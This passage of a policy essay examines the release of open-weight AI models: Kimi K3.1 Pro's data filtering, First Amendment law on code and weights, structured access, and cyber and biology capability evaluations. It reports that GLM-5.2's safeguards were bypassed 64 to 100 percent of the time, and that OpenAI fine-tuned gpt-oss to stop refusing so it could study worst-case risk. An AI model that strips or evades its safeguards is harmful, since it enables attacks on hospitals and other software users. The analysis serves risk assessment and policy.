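In October 2026, before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI applied the idea to hacking. The model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although the company had not intended this. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

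Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The version without the cuts succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released one on 81.0 percent. The older K3 scored 33.3 percent, according to Constantin. The new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points without the cuts, which reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

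The effect was likely so much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance* for several reasons. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3, so the model already had whatever K3 knew about security, whereas *Deep Ignorance* filtered from the beginning. Moonshot's test also supplied the source code and a hint, and filtered models do well on open-book tests. I suspect the most important reason is that hacking has much in common with ordinary programming. Someone who can trace how a large program handles memory, and can write and test code for hours, has much of what an attacker needs, so a developer couldn't remove all of those skills and still have a coding model to release.

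According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot said that it did not want its open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that stronger closed models had been public for at least three months. It did not claim to have made K3.1 Pro harmless. By Moonshot's count, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above this rival to below it. Moonshot's argument is about marginal risk and does not depend on treating weights as knowledge.

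### Learning from a model and using one

The second premise is that release spreads dangerous knowledge. One objection is that nobody learns anything by reading weights, and the harm comes from running them. A supporter of the premise can reply that nobody learns anything by reading the genetic sequence either, and that Bostrom's definition requires only that the information enable someone to do harm. This answers the objection, but it also extends the label to any file a machine can do harm with, including a compiled computer virus and the instructions that steer a cutting machine in a weapons factory. The label is then little help in deciding whether to worry about what people might find out or about what their machines might do.

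Running a model sometimes spreads knowledge in the ordinary sense. A person who asks how a laboratory technique works and remembers the answer can then manage without the model. But the same person could have learned it through hosted access, so a developer who fears this has to control the answers as well as the weights.

In other cases the user learns nothing. Someone who uses a model to break into a server may never find out which flaw it used. If every copy of the model stopped working tomorrow, they would be no better at hacking than before. Describing weights as information therefore fits the student of the laboratory technique much better than it fits the hacker.

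As the third premise states, developers cannot recall published weights. Yet using K3.1 Pro, unlike remembering a fact, requires a machine that can store and run it. Though governments cannot erase a fact from people's memories, they can regulate chips and data centres. Permanence also matters less once better models are widely available or defenders have repaired the weaknesses that a model could exploit. There is now little reason, for example, to want GPT-2 recalled.

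### Which rules for dangerous knowledge?

Even if all three premises were true, the right rules would not be obvious, because fields that handle dangerous knowledge have very different ones. Computer security researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them, while nuclear weapons designers do not publish their work. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked what explains such differences and warned AI researchers against simply adopting the practices of computer security.

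Shevlane and Dafoe first consider who would have obtained the knowledge anyway. Publication adds little for an attacker who could make the discovery alone or get it from other attackers. But they reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, since every group could say so. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

This makes Moonshot's comparison with DeepSeek look weaker. Its wider principle, that open weights should stay behind the best closed models, can at least serve as a rule for everyone, but the limit would rise whenever a closed developer released a stronger model. The delay may be short. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

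Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people who are capable enough to apply the research but not to have produced it, a range they call the "Goldilocks zone". A scientific insight helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. Weights are especially useful to people who cannot afford the training. These people must still be able to afford to run the largest models, though *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* mentions developers who have run Kimi K3 on clusters of consumer graphics cards. A model that carries out an attack by itself also lowers the skill its user needs, so the zone probably now includes people whom a scientific paper would never have helped.

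Whether disclosure helps defenders more than attackers depends on whether a good defence exists and how fast it can spread. A software company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to its users automatically. But when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Disclosing the design of a uranium centrifuge is even worse for defenders, because it does not help anyone build better shelters against nuclear weapons.

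In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to fix than software vulnerabilities, because much of it would exploit ordinary social life. Criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and a software patch can't change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. They tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. Their analysis covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress, which might outweigh the harm.

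The dispute over models such as GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro is largely about software, where flaws can be repaired. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues for wide access because defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. Saxe also notes that attackers have for several years had AI tools for deceiving people, but have not transformed their operations.

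Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, prefers to give defenders a head start. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that selected defenders with access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

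Both sides agree that defenders can use these models to find flaws, but much of the benefit depends on how quickly those flaws are repaired. Someone has to write each repair, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. A hospital that takes six months to update its computers gains little from a defender finding a flaw in the first week, and once the repair is public, attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was.

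## Whether publishing weights counts as speech

In American constitutional law, the question is whether publishing weights communicates ideas, which is more specific than whether weights contain information. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", so if publishing weights does communicate ideas, a government ban on it may be censorship. Several groups raised this objection in 2024, when the NTIA asked for comments on open-weight models. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), for example, argued that the amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

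Courts considering such a claim first ask whether the amendment covers the activity. If it does, they ask how strong a justification the government needs. Under strict scrutiny, the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy, and courts often use it when a law is aimed at what something does and limits expression only incidentally. The law must then serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restrict speech no more than that interest requires. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing instead of penalising them afterwards.

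No American court appears to have decided whether weights are speech. AI companies have brought First Amendment cases over other issues. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) reports that xAI challenged a California law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data, and was appealing after a judge refused to block it. Anthropic mostly won a case over the federal government's decision to blacklist it as a supply-chain risk, according to Giga.law's *Judge Says U.S. Ban Violated Anthropic’s First Amendment Rights*. The closest precedents concern encryption programs, DVDs and printable guns.

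### The code cases

In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it along with the source code, the program's text in a language programmers can read. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence. He sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled for him by two votes to one.

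In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Fletcher (1999) reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer, but Fletcher rejected the idea that any functionality at all removes constitutional protection. Fletcher held that the government's licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint because it set no firm deadline for a decision, gave officials almost unlimited discretion and allowed no appeal to a court.

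Fletcher called the holding narrow and said that much software is surely not expressive. The court took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The version of Snuffle that Bernstein submitted could not encrypt anything, because he had left out an essential component. Judge Nelson, who dissented, considered source code a tool for building an encryption machine and thought that most people who received it would want to use it rather than discuss it. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing. The opinion is therefore not binding, though other courts still cite it.

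Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. Officials allowed him to export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained restricted software. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) held for the Sixth Circuit that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Martin compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read either. On this view, what the code can do matters only in deciding whether the government may regulate it. The government has to show that the harms are real and that its rule will reduce them, and national security can outweigh the interest in free speech. The court sent the case back without deciding whether it did so here.

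*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The defendant had posted its source code and object code online, despite a federal law against distributing such tools. Judge Krause explained in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) that the Second Circuit treated code differently depending on whom the programmer was addressing. Commands to a computer are never speech in the constitutional sense, messages to the program's user sometimes are, and code shown to another programmer presumably is, even if it is object code. Even so, the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law because it was aimed at the program's ability to unlock discs.

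These decisions suggest different tests for weights. Under *Bernstein*, a court would ask whether people in the field actually use weights to express ideas, while under *Junger* it might be enough that they could do so. A court following *Corley* would ask who was communicating with whom.

The Third Circuit reconsidered all three cases in February 2026, in a suit by Defense Distributed, which publishes files for making guns on 3D printers. New Jersey had made it a crime to give such files to people in the state who are not registered or licensed as gun manufacturers. Judge Krause held that the First Amendment does not automatically cover code. Anyone claiming its protection must show that the use the law restricts communicates ideas. A court should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code communicates, if anything.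 Defense Distributed lost because its complaint described the files too vaguely for the court to apply this test.

Defense Distributed had also argued that its files were speech because they were information. Krause replied that courts have treated aeronautical charts as technical tools, more like a compass than a book, even though they convey information. So even if weights are information, that alone would not make publishing them speech in the Third Circuit.

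Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more" or only code that shows further signs of expressiveness. The docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (Supreme Court, 2026) lists New Jersey's opposition, filed on November 25, but does not yet show whether the justices will take the case.

### Weights as instructions to a machine

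The best-known argument against a right to publish weights comes from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). Its first premise is that source code is protected because people use it to express ideas to each other. Rozenshtein says the slogan "code is speech" misreads *Bernstein*, which showed only that something can be both code and speech. He also argues that an object isn't speech just because people can learn from it, and borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand someone the lock and let them take it apart, but if that made the lock speech, every object would be speech about itself.

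The second premise is that weights serve as instructions to a machine. Even an expert cannot understand a model by reading its weights, and has to run it or analyse it with other software. Rozenshtein says in one place that weights function "solely" as instructions and in another that they "primarily" do. The weaker claim is easier to defend and is enough to support the conclusion that there is no general right to distribute weights. Research papers and human-readable source code would keep their protection.

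Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. Someone might post weights to protest AI regulation, and a court would apply something like intermediate scrutiny. A ban on distributing weights could also violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate the rights of players. Rozenshtein replies that most people use models through hosted access and don't need the weights. That reply depends on hosted access remaining available, and governments can restrict it too, as the US did with its export order to Anthropic in June 2026.

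*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a Lawfare article by Rozenshtein and two co-authors, adds that nobody writes weights either, since a training program produces them. The Supreme Court generally treats conduct as communication if someone intends a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it, and the article argues that weights meet neither condition.

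More recent papers largely agree. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) write that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) argue that distributing weights is conduct because people do not use them to communicate.

### Weights as an edited collection

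Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, reaches almost the opposite result. Courts have often let governments restrict the distribution of instructions, and Paradis puts algorithms in that category but regards weights as data. A language model's weights, in this view, represent a large collection of speech. Developers choose which texts go into the collection and how much influence each has, as an anthology's editor might. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated curating other people's speech as expressive, even when algorithms do it. Paradis concludes that laws targeting the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny. The argument does not extend to models that predict protein folding or play Go.

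Paradis answers the objection that nobody can read weights by noting that nobody can read the marks on a compact disc either. This seems partly right, since a novel spelled out in ones and zeros would still be a novel, as the *Corley* court observed. But a CD player, like decryption software, returns only what someone put in, whereas a language model mostly produces new text.

Paradis also argues that weights carry a point of view, since a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, makes the related argument that shaping a model's values is a form of expression. Anthropic does this by writing a "constitution" of values and training its Claude models to follow it.

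These are good reasons to distrust a law that punishes a model's political slant, but they are less convincing against a law that restricts weights because the model can break into computers. A law dictating which security material Moonshot had to leave out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data would interfere with something like editing, while one based on the finished model's score in a hacking test would concern what the weights do, as the DVD law did in *Corley*.

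Some supporters of constitutional protection also want better arguments. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who was looking for cases that would show that creating, distributing and using advanced AI is protected expression. Ball thought this would mean moving beyond "code is speech".

### Textbooks, research models and printed weights

Some weights are plainly speech. A textbook that explains a single unit with weights of 0.5 and −0.1 uses those numbers to communicate with a reader, just as it might use an equation. A large model's weights are harder to classify because there are billions or trillions of them, and nobody chose any of them to communicate an idea.

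Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's internal computations, could weaken the claim that weights are unreadable. According to the Lawfare article, leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing to begin to understand one medium-sized model. Better methods would let people learn more from weights, but something can be informative without having been written as a message, as a genome is to a biologist. The claim to protection is stronger when a researcher sends colleagues a small model to demonstrate a mechanism found inside it, because the weights are then evidence in a scientific exchange, much like code that one programmer shows another.

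The same goes for a model published as a scientific result. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, reported that filtering the training data removed a dangerous kind of knowledge. Other scientists could check that finding much more easily with the weights than by training the model again. Fletcher made a similar point in Bernstein's favour, noting that other cryptographers could compile source code and test it. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment may protect scientific data, but replies that the main use of weights is to run the model. That is clearly true of a commercial model such as Kimi K3, but it may not be true of a small model that only researchers download. The Third Circuit's test would let a court treat the two differently. Even then, a law aimed at what the research model can do would probably face only intermediate scrutiny.

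Printing weights in a book is a less realistic case, but it is worth considering because the encryption rules exempted printed code. Officials still reserved the right to restrict print that a machine could easily scan. Snuffle filled fewer than four pages, but at 400 numbers to a page, the largest GPT-2 would fill about 7,500 volumes of 500 pages each, and Kimi K3 would fill about 14 million.

Books of printed weights would store the model in a form that is very slow to load into a computer. Printing does not make the numbers easier to understand, so it is hard to see why it should turn them into speech, unless the book is a protest or a work of art. Nelson thought the exemption for print showed that the government was concerned with working software, not ideas. A government could exempt printed weights for the same reason, and it would lose very little control over a large model by doing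 so.

### Protecting what a model writes

The First Amendment could protect a model's outputs without protecting its weights. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues for protecting outputs partly on the basis of readers' rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. If people have a right to read that, Barthold reasons, they have a right to read what a language model writes, whether or not it has a human author. Barthold also argues that AI companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set a model's guardrails. Mark and Scher would protect outputs because people use language models as tools for their own speech.

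Rozenshtein and colleagues, writing in Lawfare, are more doubtful. They point out that ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing, so the description is hardly a message from them. But they still expect courts to strike down a law that forbade AI systems to criticise the government. The first court to face the question, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said it was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Lyons (2026) reports that the case then settled, and argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many outputs do deserve protection.

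A law that forbids model outputs explaining how to grow a certain pathogen restricts hosted and open-weight models alike. If someone hosts the model, a law against posting its weights still lets people get that explanation, so people who want to read it have a weaker complaint against the second law.

Barthold's argument could still apply to weights in some cases. The Supreme Court held in 1959 that a city could not hold a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in the shop, because the bookseller would then stock fewer books and the public would have less to read. If a model were available only as a download, a ban on distributing its weights would restrict the public in a similar way.

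### What the First Amendment limits

The First Amendment restrains governments, not private developers, so OpenAI needed no constitutional justification for holding back GPT-2, and the researchers who wanted the weights had no free-speech right to them. If publishing weights is speech, the First Amendment would probably also make it harder for a government to order a developer to release them.

A ruling that weights are speech would make government restrictions harder to defend but would not rule them out. *Bernstein* mentions that a government could block publication by proving that it would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. This test is very demanding, and the government did not try to meet it for Snuffle. A government could also use a licensing system with the safeguards Fletcher listed: a short, fixed time limit, prompt review by a court, and a requirement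 that the censor go to court and prove its case. Mark and Scher think that a system for approving model releases could meet such conditions, but that secrecy orders on AI research papers would be presumptively unconstitutional. If they are right, the government could restrict weights more easily than the papers that explain how to produce them. OpenAI made a similar distinction in 2019, when it published its method but withheld the larger models. US export rules also exclude some published material, an exception that Harvard Law Review connects with First Amendment values.

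Protected speech can still be dangerous, so a developer cannot decide whether to release a model by asking whether its weights are speech. A government defending a ban under intermediate scrutiny would face some of the same factual questions as a cautious developer. It would have to show that the harm is real and that the ban would reduce it. If anyone could download an equally capable model from a foreign website, the publisher could argue that the ban achieves very little.

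## Weights as a capability or dual-use tool

The encryption disputes of the 1990s also interested philosophers, because the two sides disagreed about what software is. *Software, Abstraction, and Ontology* (Colburn, 1999) describes an author whose book on cryptography came with a floppy disk of encryption programs. The State Department would not let the author export the book with the disk, although it exempted the same programs printed in the book. The author's supporters saw the software as text, and therefore as speech, while officials saw it as a dangerous machine.

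Colburn agreed that software seems to be both, but rejected the popular idea that it is a machine made of text. Programmers describe a program in text, but the computer runs a pattern of electrical charges in its memory. Early programmers had to create that pattern by hand, setting a row of switches for each line of ones and zeros. Other programs now do this work, which makes it easy to forget that the description and the running program are different. Most philosophers who write about the subject accept some version of this double nature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*.

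Like an ordinary program, weights are both a file and a tool, though they are less like text than a program is. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) builds a theory of AI release on the fact that they are both. People can inspect, copy and share the file. On the right computer, the weights can also finish an essay or sort social media posts by their politics. A developer can therefore let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the file.

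### Why holding back part of the information fails

Before hosted access became common, cautious developers mostly relied on selective disclosure, which means publishing some information about a model and keeping the rest secret. Shevlane thinks this works well for plain facts but badly for instructions, such as blueprints and software. A government can reveal how many nuclear warheads it has without revealing where they are. But the same instructions serve both good and bad purposes, so Shevlane sees "no sweet spot" between giving people too little information to use the technology at all and giving them enough for both kinds of use.

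Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. It often gave offensive replies, so the researchers published the model without the code that turns its scores into text. The release could not produce replies on its own, but some people found substitute code online and got a working chatbot that could still give offensive replies. Shevlane concedes that people who take that trouble may be more responsible on average, but this is an imprecise and insecure way to control how they use a model.

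Shevlane also classifies the staged release of GPT-2 as selective disclosure. The smaller versions were worse at writing fake news, but they were worse at everything else too, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it.

The argument is strongest where good and bad uses need the same skills. Where the skills differ, a developer can sometimes make the weights less dangerous by changing the training, an option Shevlane mentions. Filtering the training data worked fairly well for some biology but much less well for hacking.

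### Structured access and the concentration of power

Under structured access, Shevlane's alternative, the developer limits how people use a model and keeps them from altering or rebuilding it to escape those limits. Laboratories that print DNA to order work similarly. They keep the printer, screen each order for dangerous sequences, and send the customer only the DNA.

GPT-3 was an early example of structured access in AI. OpenAI allowed customers to use it to extract keywords from a passage, prohibited spam, and reviewed uses such as writing social media posts case by case. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* connects structured access with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time people can see a technology's effects, it is too late to reverse them. Under structured access, a host that discovers a serious problem can still withdraw the model or limit what it does.

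Even when a model is hosted, the same skill can have good and bad uses. A request to look for flaws in a hospital's software might come from the hospital's own security staff or from an extortionist, and the two requests could be identical. The host can at least check who is asking, look at what else they have asked for and change its mind later.

One objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies a great deal of power. They decide who may use a model and for what, they have a commercial interest in those decisions, and outsiders may have no way to challenge them. Shevlane replies that somebody else, such as a government or a neutral body, could make the rules. Alcohol sales work this way, since shops sell the alcohol but the law sets the minimum age for buying it.

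Shevlane also doubts that publishing a model spreads power as widely as people assume. Anyone who downloads the model can use it, but they have no say over how others use it. And a tool that everyone can get may mostly help those who are already powerful. For example, handcuffs are easy to buy, but this has not given ordinary people the power to arrest anyone, and employees can't use their company's surveillance software to monitor their boss.

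This is a good answer to the claim that open weights are democratic, but a weaker one to a user who fears losing access. In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models to American citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to one of them, Claude Fable 5. Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 a day later, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. A foreign hospital that had built its systems on Fable 5 would have lost access through no fault of its own, and putting the government in charge of access would not have helped. The hospital could have kept using a model whose weights it had downloaded.

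### What it means for a model to have a capability

Treating weights as a capability means asking what people can make the model do under suitable conditions, so the answer depends on which conditions count as suitable. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose a more exact definition, on which a model is able to do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when its output is best explained as directed at that task. Roughly, the model would reliably succeed if it "tried", though Harding and Sharadin do not mean that it has intentions.

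The reliability requirement excludes luck. A program that picks words at random could produce a correct legal opinion, but nobody would say it can practise law. The background conditions include the wording of the request and the software settings, and a model that fails under some conditions may succeed under others.

The "trying" clause excludes right answers that come about for the wrong reason. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model hasn't added anything. Harding and Sharadin propose changing the question in two ways. Replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer to 58, while rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should leave it the same. A model that always answers 57 fails the first test. Evaluators face a more serious version of this problem when a model has memorised the answers to a published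 test.

On this definition, a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. Training a model to refuse usually makes it less likely to try but leaves the ability in place. Even a perfect filter around a hosted model leaves the ability in place. Harding and Sharadin say that the filter "masks" the ability, as thick bubble wrap around a vase stops people from breaking it without making them any less able to break vases. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

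Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its parameters and architecture, and treat the hardware, filters and other software as background conditions. This makes a capability a property of the file's contents. They count a fine-tuned model as a new model, although they accept that if very little fine-tuning brings out an ability, the original probably had it already. That convention is awkward for decisions about release, because anyone with the file can make the new model. A developer therefore needs to know what people could afford to turn the weights into, as well as what the published version does.

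Harding and Sharadin also separate what a model can do from what a person can do with it. An inexperienced programmer might create malware with help from a model that could not create it alone. They leave such cases to another paper, but these cases matter most for harm, because a person has to obtain the model, run it and supply whatever it lacks.

An attacker who downloads a model's weights will choose its tools and won't install monitoring, so the weights may be the only part of the system that the attacker could not have supplied alone. EHO Musings' *Open vs. Closed Weights* (2026), a post on a personal blog, argues that risk depends mostly on the tools, permissions and connections people give a model, and on how well they monitor it. That is a sensible warning to a company installing a model, but it doesn't show that the weights hardly matter when an attacker has them.

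### A model without a machine to run it

Suppose a small charity that has only laptops downloads GLM-5.2. The model has 744 billion parameters (Sivesind 2026, *Alert*), so its weights take up 744 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues 2025) estimates that running a model takes about 20 percent more memory than the weights alone, which brings the total to roughly 893 gigabytes. An NVIDIA H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the charity would need seven. At the price of about $32,000 each given in *Beyond Release*, the chips would cost about $224,000, not including a server.

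By Harding and Sharadin's definition, GLM-5.2 can write software even while it sits on the charity's disk, because it would do so under some conditions, but the charity can't use it to write software. In Solaiman and colleagues' terms, the model is available but not accessible. They divide accessibility into resourcing (the computers and money to run a model), technical usability (such as whether a beginner can work it) and utility (how well it serves the purpose, which can depend on factors such as documentation). Better accessibility also helps malicious users. A simple chat window, for example, lets people with few computer skills use a model for harm.

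The charity can easily solve its problem by renting computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on long simulated cyberattacks, each using up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one such run costs $46 at the developer's advertised price. So lacking a data centre will not stop many people who can pay a modest bill, though the company that rents them the computers might notice what they are doing.

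Accessibility also increases over time, because the published file remains available while chips get cheaper and engineers find ways to compress models. A developer that relies on a model's size for safety has to consider the computers people will have in a few years as well as the ones they have now.

### Measuring GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, evaluated GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on rented servers instead of using Z.ai's own service, where results might have differed. To check its setup, CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It then gave the model tools and a limited budget of tokens or messages for each task, and compared it with hosted American models whose external filters were switched off for the tests.

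CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports results from ExploitBench, CTF-Archive and PortBench. In ExploitBench, a model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and has to build the most powerful attack it can. CTF-Archive is a set of hacking puzzles. In PortBench, the model has to rewrite a program in another programming language.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
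|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (milestones reached) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive, hardest set (puzzles solved) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench (hidden checks passed) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

CAISI also combined the results of many tests into one score per model. It assumed that the chance of success depends only on the gap between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

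chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On the scale CAISI uses for its charts, a model's odds of success rise tenfold with every 400 points, so a model with an even chance at a task would succeed about 91 percent of the time if it scored 400 points higher. GLM-5.2's hacking score was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

A model's score depends on the conditions of the test. GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10 percent worse in mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. ExploitBench limited each model to 300 messages per task, but a patient attacker might allow more. AISI gave GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 shorter hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It still thought it had probably slightly underestimated what open models could do, because it had not tried to optimise their performance.

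CAISI separately tested which requests GLM-5.2 would refuse. It refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack without stating such a purpose. Because people who run the model themselves can bypass its safeguards, CAISI regards these results as a minimum for how easily someone could misuse it.

The most useful statements about a capability include the conditions it depends on. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the two agencies that tested Kimi K3 described it as "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it and gives it initial access to the network. A hospital can use that statement to ask whether its network is weakly defended and how an attacker would first get in.

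### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

CAISI finished its assessment about three weeks after Z.ai had published the weights, too late to affect the release. In August 2025, OpenAI tested gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, before releasing it. Developers had usually reported how often a new open model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates describe only the model as released, and that a determined attacker would change it.

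They therefore took the role of an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they made versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests and were as good as they could make them at biology or hacking. OpenAI did not publish these versions.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether attackers could bring the model up to "High" capability, a level in OpenAI's safety policy, and whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, a model at the "High" level gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating known biological threats.

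OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in biology or hacking. In OpenAI's tests, it did worse overall than o3, a hosted model that the company had also placed below High. The altered model answered written biology questions very well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model, with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities already available, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

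This study comes much closer to the right question than a count of refusals does, because it tests what somebody could make from the weights. It probably overstates how far gpt-oss was ahead of other open models, since OpenAI did not give those models the same extra training. It could also understate the eventual danger, because released weights stay available permanently and attackers after 2025 will have better methods and cheaper computing. OpenAI was also judging its own product, though it involved outside testers.

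OpenAI defined its High threshold by what a novice could do with the model's help, but its tests mostly measured how well the model answered questions.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions on how to do the work, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

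The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Because so few people succeeded, the result is compatible with anything from AI greatly reducing the chance of success to making it 2.6 times as likely.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, though chance could explain a difference of that size. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

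By mid-2025 leading models were outscoring experts on written biology tests, and Hong and colleagues had arranged access without the usual safety filters. But participants still had to get the right answer out of the model, recognise it and carry it out by hand. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often suggested wrong sequences and materials, which a novice would struggle to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical work.

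A study in which novices only answer questions or write code, such as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), can't detect most of these difficulties. It can show that a model gives people better answers, but not that it improves their practical ability in a laboratory.

The laboratory trial is weak evidence about today's models, because they are much stronger than those of mid-2025 and people have had more practice with them. The trial also provides little evidence about hacking, where a model can carry out the work itself and its user does not need manual skill. Test scores for hacking are therefore a better guide to what a user could do than test scores for biology.

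### When "dual-use" covers too much

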